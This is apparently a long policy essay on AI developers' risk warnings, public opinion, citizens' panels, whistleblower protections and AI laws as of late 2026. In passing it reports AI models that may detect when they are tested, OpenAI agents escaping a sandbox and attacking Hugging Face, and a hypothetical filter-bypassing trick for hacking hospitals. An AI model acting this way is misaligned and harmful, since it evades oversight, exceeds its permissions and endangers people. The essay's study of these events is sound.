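The smaller admissions are more informative than general warnings about existential risk. A general warning makes a company's product sound powerful, but admitting that its models may detect when they are being tested, or that it can't accurately measure how fast they are improving, doesn't help it sell shares. These admissions raise doubts about whether the company can keep launching products. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research made this point in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*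 (2026), saying that "model misbehavior" mattered to whether AI companies could grow. He thought small investors had "every reason to question that path".

OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit the marketing theory neatly either. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which would be odd if the warning was meant to sell shares. But as Basu noted, the company was also reported to be seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, so it wasn't giving up funding on principle.

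Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, after Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei promised the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The promise was easy to make on a day when the shares had gone up. Anthropic hasn't yet faced a situation where a delay would badly hurt its share price, and what it does then will show whether he means it.

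David Sacks suspects a different motive, and has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would push its competitors aside. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments, as Daily Sabah reports. The motive is plausible, because a rule that costs every company the same amount can hurt some much more than others. A law that cost each developer $50 million would take less than 0.05% of Anthropic's cash, but could put a start-up out of business.

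This is a good reason to read a company's proposed laws carefully and exempt small developers from the expensive parts. It doesn't show that the risk is invented, since a company can profit from exaggerating a real danger. Open discussion also makes this kind of lobbying harder, because Sacks, LeCun and the start-ups can answer in public. They would have much less chance to answer if Anthropic made its case only in private meetings with officials.

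### Distraction and backlash

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objects that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. Whittaker told reporters that "the real danger is not in the future" but in the present, through job losses, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. This is a serious problem when companies choose the subject, because an executive discussing superintelligence on television isn't answering questions about how the company's product has already affected people's jobs.

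Whittaker's objection supports a wider discussion, and the public would probably raise present-day concerns without prompting. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos on the dangers of AI's growth. In the poll, 73% of Americans considered the hacking of secure computer systems a high risk, 65% the loss of many jobs, and 62% people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Only 33% said this of human extinction, so public concern wouldn't explain why companies might talk mostly about it.

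The biologists at Asilomar also chose what to discuss, and they left out weapons and the alteration of human beings. A panel of outsiders would have been more likely to ask about those topics.

Amodei himself has worried that alarm about AI can backfire. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In his account, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, and they demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it. He thought a backlash was inevitable and that it left the subject polarised and gridlocked. By 2025, he wrote, politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks, although the real danger was closer.

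He concluded that people should discuss the risks soberly, admit how uncertain they are, and ask for limited rules until there is stronger evidence. That is good advice, but his explanation of the backlash is an impression that leaves out other possible causes, such as the lack of any visible disaster in those years and politicians' hope of beating China. Sobriety didn't protect Amodei either. Trump, who called warnings about AI a "hoax", rejected his September essay even though it came after several real break-ins and proposed a gradual slowdown.

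If developers kept quiet about risks to avoid a backlash, the public would first learn of them from an accident and would be far angrier at companies that had known all along. The worry about alarming people is a reason to word warnings carefully and publish the evidence with them.

### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI repeatedly since 2025, and most answers lean towards caution. Three polls came out shortly before the November 2026 elections, including the ABC poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a national survey by the research centre AP-NORC, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers voters in Georgia.

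| Sample and date | Main result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 73% want slow, heavily regulated development; 5% want it as fast as possible | Future of Life Institute |
| 2,140 US adults, 24 to 28 September 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast; 8% say too slowly | Labow |
| 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, 7 to 15 October 2026 | Nearly 70% want the government to do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
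| 2,545 US adults, 9 to 13 October 2026 | 57% say AI is bad for society; 42% say it is good | The Pulse of NH |

The margins of error on the 2026 polls are between two and about three percentage points, so sampling error can't explain results this lopsided. The wording of the questions matters more. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, gave people a short description of "superhuman AI" before asking about it, and 64% said it should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. That is easy to agree with if no one mentions the downsides of waiting. The later polls, by organisations that don't campaign on the subject, also found people wary, which makes the institute's result more believable.

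Democratic and Republican voters differ, as Amodei feared, but not enough to produce gridlock among them. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, two-thirds of people, including 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. But when asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of people in the AP-NORC poll and 49% in the ABC poll trusted neither.

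Public opinion of AI is mixed. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. But few expected large benefits for everyone. Only 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and 13% saw a big chance that it would create many new jobs. Swiss respondents were more hopeful, and 56% of them thought AI would significantly improve health care and diagnosis. Developers who believe AI's benefits are enormous have evidently not persuaded most Americans, so they have a selfish reason to join a discussion of both costs and benefits.

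A government cannot work out from any of these headline results how long to delay anything. A person who says that AI is developing too fast might want a ten-year pause or better labels on fake videos. To learn more, researchers have to give people information and time.

### Citizens' panels

The EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, tried this in November 2025. It wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland whom the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were free and willing to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 by a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

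The lottery corrected some, but not all, of the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. People with university degrees made up 44% of questionnaire respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. People on the political right made up 11% of respondents and 8% of the final group. About nine in ten people who got the letter never replied, so nobody knows how their views would have compared.

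Over two weekends the participants learned about AI, chose their own issues and drafted 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, long-term research funding, help for workers who have to change careers, and labels for work made by people. They also wanted limits on AI systems' freedom to make decisions by themselves, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". These sensible, rather moderate ideas don't support the fear that ordinary people would panic if asked. The participants addressed their proposals to politicians and society at large, and nobody had promised to act on them.

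Other panels have been larger or shorter. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people for a single day and sent recommendations on skills, health data and democratic oversight to the Scottish and UK governments, according to the university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. In October 2025 a Stanford group ran a deliberation on the rules in Colorado's AI law, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes comparison groups of 273 and 67 people, so the researchers can separate the effects of the deliberation from those of that month's news.

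In November 2025 the same group partnered with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash to gather 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Participants received balanced briefing papers vetted by academics and non-profits, questioned experts, and talked in small groups online. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they liked agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses with safeguards, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent completes an action.

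People said what would change their minds, which polls miss, and a company could follow their advice without much trouble. But in its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, Meta describes the findings and calls public consultation an important step without naming any product or policy that it changed or promised to change. The guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them, not whether companies should be building more autonomous systems at all.

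OpenAI has the clearest example of a public consultation that changed a developer's policy. It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts, then compared their choices with its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants agreed with the company's reading of the document about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible.

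The exercise was modest. OpenAI chose the prompts, required everyone to read English, and never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood them. It said that changes to the most basic rules were less likely to be adopted. Its staff acknowledged that a process with so many automated steps might not seem legitimate. But the company told people which kinds of suggestion it had accepted and which it hadn't, and it released the data, which is more than Meta did.

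The public record so far shows no case of a panel leading a developer to delay, cancel or slow down a model. Elections may have had more influence. The Korea Times wrote that alarm about AI arguably helped the Democrats to their sweeping win in November, through voters' dislike of data centres. Even before the vote, Anthropic planned to list public hostility to AI as a key risk to its business, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, which cites CNBC.

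A company that treats public opinion as a business risk may respond by becoming more careful or by spending more on advertising. A public panel could push it towards being more careful if the company named a decision that was still open, such as how long to wait before releasing a model, showed the participants its evidence, and promised to answer each recommendation publicly. OpenAI has already done something similar on the question of how its models should behave.

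## Employees who speak out

A citizens' panel can question only the evidence a company shows it. The people who know what the company left out are mostly its own employees. What they may say, and when they should say it, depends on what they are trying to achieve.

| What the employee does | Evidence needed | Protection deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent: objects to a decision inside the company | An honest reason, even a hunch | No loss of pay, position or prospects |
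| Whistleblowing: reports a breach of law or company policy to someone with the power to act | Specific facts that make a breach likely, though not proof | Legal protection from retaliation, even for handing over confidential documents |
| Public forecast: warns everyone that the technology is dangerous | Reasoning, and an honest account of how sure the speaker is | No punishment for an opinion that gives away no secrets |
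| Resignation statement: explains in public why the employee left | First-hand knowledge for each claim about the employer | Pay and shares already earned, and no contract that forbids criticism |

The more harm a mistaken claim could do, the more evidence an employee should have before making it. If an engineer raises a mistaken worry in a meeting, it wastes an hour of colleagues' time. A mistaken report to a regulator can put innocent people under investigation, so a whistleblower needs facts, but shouldn't need proof, since finding it is the investigators' job. Unlike a forecast, a resignation statement often contains accusations against particular people. Readers tend to treat all of it as eyewitness testimony, so the writer has to separate what they saw from what they fear.

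It is acceptable for employees to say much more than they have a duty to say. Someone who notices a fault in a model almost always has a duty to tell a colleague who can fix it, because doing so takes little effort and nobody else may have noticed. An employee has a duty to go outside the company only when the harm would be grave, the employee knows something specific that outsiders don't, the company has failed to act, and the person who hears the warning could do something about it. Hardly anyone has a duty to make public forecasts, but people who do talk about the risks in public have a duty not to sound calmer than they are.

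### The Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, wrote that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo refused and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

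Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been there, and that he hadn't known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Days later, Gizmodo reported on leaked documents containing such terms, signed by Altman and other senior executives. Being too busy to read the documents closely would not be much of a defence when the clause could cost a former employee millions.

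OpenAI then promised not to cancel anyone's equity and to release former staff from the agreements. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee had been told, and that anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say so. A secret ban on criticism does more damage than ordinary confidentiality, since outsiders can't tell whether former employees are silent because they are satisfied or because they signed.

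On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave a name. The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' dangers and have only weak obligations to share it. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they worried about were perfectly legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

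1. Make no agreement that bans criticism about risks, and don't punish critics by taking away what they have earned.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

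William Saunders, one of the signers, explained how this would work in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In his example of good practice, an employee reports a concern anonymously, and company policy requires an answer within 30 days. When she hears nothing, she talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible. In his bad example, an employee ignores the process and posts a rant that includes the company's intellectual property. Saunders also thought it wrong to submit trade secrets unrelated to any danger through an anonymous reporting channel in the hope that they would leak.

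OpenAI responded that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its safety committee, which board members helped to lead, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reported that Google declined to comment. The company hotline fell short of the signers' request that regulators and an independent body also receive reports.

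Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, objected in *The Open Letter* that the signers had focused on legal protection and neglected the dangers themselves. The letter does contain little about what the signers had seen. But their complaint was that they couldn't speak freely, and it is a lot to ask everyone to risk as much money as Kokotajlo did.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in place by January 2026, allows staff and contractors to report to outside authorities without telling the company, and it forbids managers from retaliating against anyone who reports in good faith. The policy handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. If an employee reports fraud, investigators collect documents, interview people and normally give an update within 30 days. If the employee reports that a model is unsafe, the compliance team checks whether the right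 people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this check is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

There is a reason for the difference, since two careful people can disagree about whether a model is safe without either being at fault. But the check is weak. The two employees who complained about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had written to top executives, so the right people already knew and had already decided. A review of only who was deciding, and with what information, might well have found nothing wrong. The policy also falls well short of the fourth principle, because it lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct and, outside its appendix for the European Union, makes no exception for an employee whose other attempts have failed.

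### The warnings of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter that referred to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford and warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises". According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), many commentators guessed that Anthropic had compromised on safety. A departing employee doesn't owe anyone an explanation, but this warning was hard to act on because readers couldn't tell whether it described a problem at Anthropic or the state of the world.

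The largest group of employees spoke out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. It didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers.

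A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. They include 533 Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Judging by their comments, some of the signers agreed on little. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

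In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement as companies by the next day. Employees who signed were therefore mostly agreeing with their bosses, which took less courage than signing the 2024 letter. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost one in four, withheld their names.

Six weeks later one of the named signers, Jacob Coxon, went much further. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are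 “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes the posts, which had more than 150 million views within two days.

Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while they "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If that is true, they have broken the duty to be candid that anyone speaking publicly about these risks has.

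Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon, though not on every point. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade, only a few years away, while Hubinger's figure covers ten years. Hubinger also didn't repeat Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

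Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he attacked both companies, and a slowdown would probably cost OpenAI money too.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) and NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) both report that neither company commented when asked. Four days after the posts, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman soon wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Coxon's posts may have prompted them to speak sooner. But Pachocki had publicly supported a slower pace two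 days before the resignation, and Amodei had signed the July statement, so their opinions were probably changing anyway.

The journalist Emily Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon never told people what to do about the danger. This is a fair criticism as far as the general public is concerned, since his advice was mainly for other researchers. He urged them to call for different conditions, and he also thought that agreements between American companies had become more realistic. Still, employees don't have to know how to fix a danger in order to report it.

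The non-profit Palisade Research then published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda, who had signed the 2024 letter, put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and says he would leave otherwise. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

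Irving told Reuters that Amodei's plan was too weak, because companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem and could simply stop on their own. A company that shared his estimate of an even chance of extinction would have a strong reason to stop, since losing a market is trivial by comparison. Its leaders could still reply, as companies usually do, that a rival would carry on.

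Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety researchers are over-represented. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed a much wider range of AI researchers in December 2024. The 1,489 who answered a question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power for humanity gave it a median chance of 10% and an average of 18%. Nanda's estimate is therefore fairly typical, while Irving's is far above the median. However, only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted responded, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so.

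### What the law protects

By the definitions at the start of this section, Coxon was not a whistleblower, although Axios called him one. He reported no breach of any law or policy, and he told the public, not an authority. American law gives little specific protection to that kind of speech.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has protected some AI workers since January 2026. Its whistleblower section covers companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. In January, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, identified only two such companies, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models were below that threshold, which suggests that at least one was above it and that the section now covers Anthropic too.

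Any employee of such a company can report a violation of the law to the authorities, including a failure to follow the company's own published safety framework or a false statement about catastrophic risk. A smaller group, called covered employees, can also report a danger that breaks no law. Their jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. LawAI thinks most people who work on safety probably qualify, but a court may have to decide. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify.

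According to the text at FindLaw, covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company can't punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that prevents it. If they sue, they need only show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports every quarter with directors, except any director a report accuses.

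The law leaves out a lot:

- It protects reports to authorities and managers. Employees who go to a journalist or post on X get nothing from it.
- Contractors aren't covered, though companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. Outside evaluators aren't covered either.
- A danger has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack would have had to expect far more damage than it seems to have done.
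- The model must be helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. If a criminal directs it to attack a power grid, the danger doesn't count.
- The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

LawAI also points out that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. The smallest company that counts as large under SB 53 earns that in about ten minutes. An employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat, because a court can award damages and order the company to stop. The public can't yet tell how often employees have used the law, because the attorney general doesn't have to publish yearly summaries of their reports until 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

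The European Union goes further in one respect, since its law can protect people who go public. According to the guidance for European staff in OpenAI's policy, this protection can apply if they reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if going to an authority would expose them to retaliation or let someone destroy the evidence. This is close to the fourth principle of 2024, but the EU rules cover breaches of EU law, so they may not cover a danger that is legal.

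The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed it. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no progress since the Senate sent the bill to a committee the day it was introduced. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

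### A danger that is also a secret

Three weeks before a launch, an engineer at a frontier developer might find a short trick that gets past the model's filters and makes it help hackers break into hospital networks. Her manager might think the filters are good enough. She couldn't publish her evidence, because it would be confidential and anyone who read it could use the trick.

An employee who concludes that a release is unsafe should first separate that conclusion from her results, for example that a trick worked in 43 of 50 attempts, and from the trick itself. Only the trick would be much use to an attacker, and most people who have to make a decision need only her conclusion and results.

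Next she should describe the problem in writing to her manager and whoever approves the launch, name the part of the safety framework she thinks the release would break, and ask that another team try the trick. This is fast, and it might show that she is wrong. Someone may already have a fix that will go live before the launch.

If they refuse, she can use the anonymous channel and ask for her report to reach the board's safety committee. She should state the launch date and ask for an answer before then, because the law requires only monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, and the model could be on sale before either is due. She shouldn't count on staying anonymous, since few people know about the trick.

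An employee at a company with embedded evaluators can tell them at about the same time. They can test the trick without publishing it, and they may have seen evidence that she hasn't. But SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among the people she can safely tell, so she needs the company's permission. Anthropic encourages such conversations, while OpenAI's agreement with Apollo restricts what Apollo can publish from them.

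She can go to the government next, and give officials the trick itself if they need it. A federal agency with technical staff could check it. Her legal position is surprisingly weak, though. Because human hackers would be directing the model, the danger isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many hospitals they attacked. The law might have covered it if the trick had helped someone make a biological weapon. Her best protection is to report a violation, such as the company ignoring its framework or misdescribing its safeguards, and she needs reasonable cause to believe it happened.

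She could also refuse to sign off on the launch, which is a smaller sacrifice than resigning and lets her keep working on the problem. Resigning would get more attention, but she would lose her access to the model and wouldn't know whether the company had fixed the problem.

If all of this fails and the launch is close, she may warn the public that she found a serious weakness, that the company knows, and when she reported it. With this warning, attackers learn that a weakness exists but not where to look. OpenAI and Anthropic made the same choice about internet cryptography. A journalist could ask an independent expert to confirm the weakness in private, so the public wouldn't have to rely on her word alone.

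She shouldn't publish the trick. Attackers could use it within hours, while hospitals could do little with it. That would change only if attackers already had it and the hospitals could use the details to protect themselves.

How quickly an employee should go from the company's internal channel to the government depends on how the company releases the model. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can add a filter or withdraw the model the day after a mistake. But it can't take back weights it has published, so in that case the employee has a good reason to go to the government without waiting for the internal channel to finish.

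### What insiders can't see or prove

Companies can fairly object that one employee sees only part of what they do. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in future. His charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly is therefore a judgement about the race as a whole, and outsiders can learn little from it about what happens inside the company. He couldn't have learned much about that in four months anyway.

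Executives also see only part of the picture. The leaders of OpenAI's incident response didn't know about the agents' message board when their own staff had already seen it. The objection is therefore a good reason for employees to take their concerns to someone who knows more before they go public, and for companies to make that easy, but it is a poor reason for employees to stay silent. Outsiders who arrive after an incident also miss things. Gioino reports that Alan Chan of GovAI called the AI tools investigators used to review the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable". This makes people who were there more valuable as witnesses.

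Agreement among many employees of one company is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. The 533 signers from Anthropic probably see different parts of the company, but many of them joined because they already worried about AI, and they talk to one another every day. Agreement between people at rival companies is better evidence.

Forecasts of extinction are harder to defend because they are almost impossible to check. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to check them, and survival may be only weak evidence against them. Suppose someone is evenly split between Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance over a decade and an estimate of 1%. If everyone is still alive ten years later, the chance that Hubinger was right falls only from 50% to about 48%, because both estimates made survival very likely.

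Reassuring forecasts have the same defect. Ten quiet years can't disprove an executive's estimate that the risk is one in a thousand, and governments have to decide what to do before those years are up. But because of this defect, listeners should give little weight to the exact number and more to the reasons and any shorter-term predictions that come with it.

Shorter-term predictions can be publicly proven wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. The forecast was wrong, which is evidence about that engineer's judgement. It doesn't necessarily apply to Coxon, who is a different person with three more years of evidence, but insiders who warn of danger would be more persuasive if they said what they expected to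 see within a year or two.

Amodei's September warning about a more capable swarm of agents is easier to check than most, because he gave it a time limit of 6 to 12 months. By September 2027, evaluators should be able to tell whether any company has such agents and whether they behave better than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

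## Self-regulation compared with law

California has made large AI developers' safety frameworks legally binding on them, so an employee who reports one of these companies for ignoring its own framework is reporting a breach of the law. Before 2026, she could only have accused the company of breaking a promise. This is a clear advantage of law over self-regulation, though law is not better in every respect.

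| | Self-regulation | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The company, or several companies together | Legislators, who often leave details to an agency |
| Who checks | The company's staff and the evaluators it invites | A public authority, with a court behind it |
| Penalty | Bad publicity, and perhaps fewer recruits and customers | Fines, lawsuits or a ban |
| Speed of amendment | Days or weeks | Usually a year or more |
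| Companies that don't join | Can ignore the rules | Have to obey if they fit the definition |
| Can the public read the rules? | If the company publishes them | Yes |

Speed is the best argument for self-regulation. About eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, six companies promised in the White House Accord that their models would not hack into systems in unintended ways. After the governor vetoed an earlier bill, California's main AI safety law took almost nine months to pass in 2025 and another three to take effect.

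But a company can weaken its rules as fast as it can strengthen them. The Future of Life Institute found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### The laws in December 2026

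SB 53, the Californian law that protects some whistleblowers, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Going by the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers have to:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publicly justify any important change to it within 30 days
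- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about how well they follow their frameworks

Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the most a court can impose is $1 million for each one.

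Under California's SB 53, AI companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check those claims but don't decide which safeguards are good enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law takes this approach because companies have most of the technical knowledge. Legislators may entrench the wrong rules if they act too early, but waiting leaves people exposed, so SB 53 mainly produces evidence for later laws. SB 53 is a form of co-regulation, since companies write the rules and the state enforces them.

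A law that holds a company to its own safety framework works only as well as the framework is written. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that a model with high hacking ability needs the extra safeguards only if it can also work by itself for long periods, which it believed this model couldn't do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported.

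A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague or modest ones. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic moved many of its commitments into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking a commitment but can't do much if it ignores a recommendation. Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and there is no public evidence that the law influenced it.

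The law's definition of a frontier model is also outdated. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than its threshold of 10^26, so they apparently don't count as frontier models in California, however capable they are. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition by 1 January 2027 and annually after that.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on the same day. Legislators rewrote it in March 2026 to match most of California's definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the main differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services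 can add reporting duties without new legislation. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act covers models that SB 53 does not. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

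An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission had proposed it only eight months earlier, so even the EU can change a law quickly when the change gives companies more time.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Officials presented it to a few companies at the White House on 4 August and chose not to publish it.

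The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term was clearly defined. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests may be classified. The framework also seems to leave out models with downloadable weights, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

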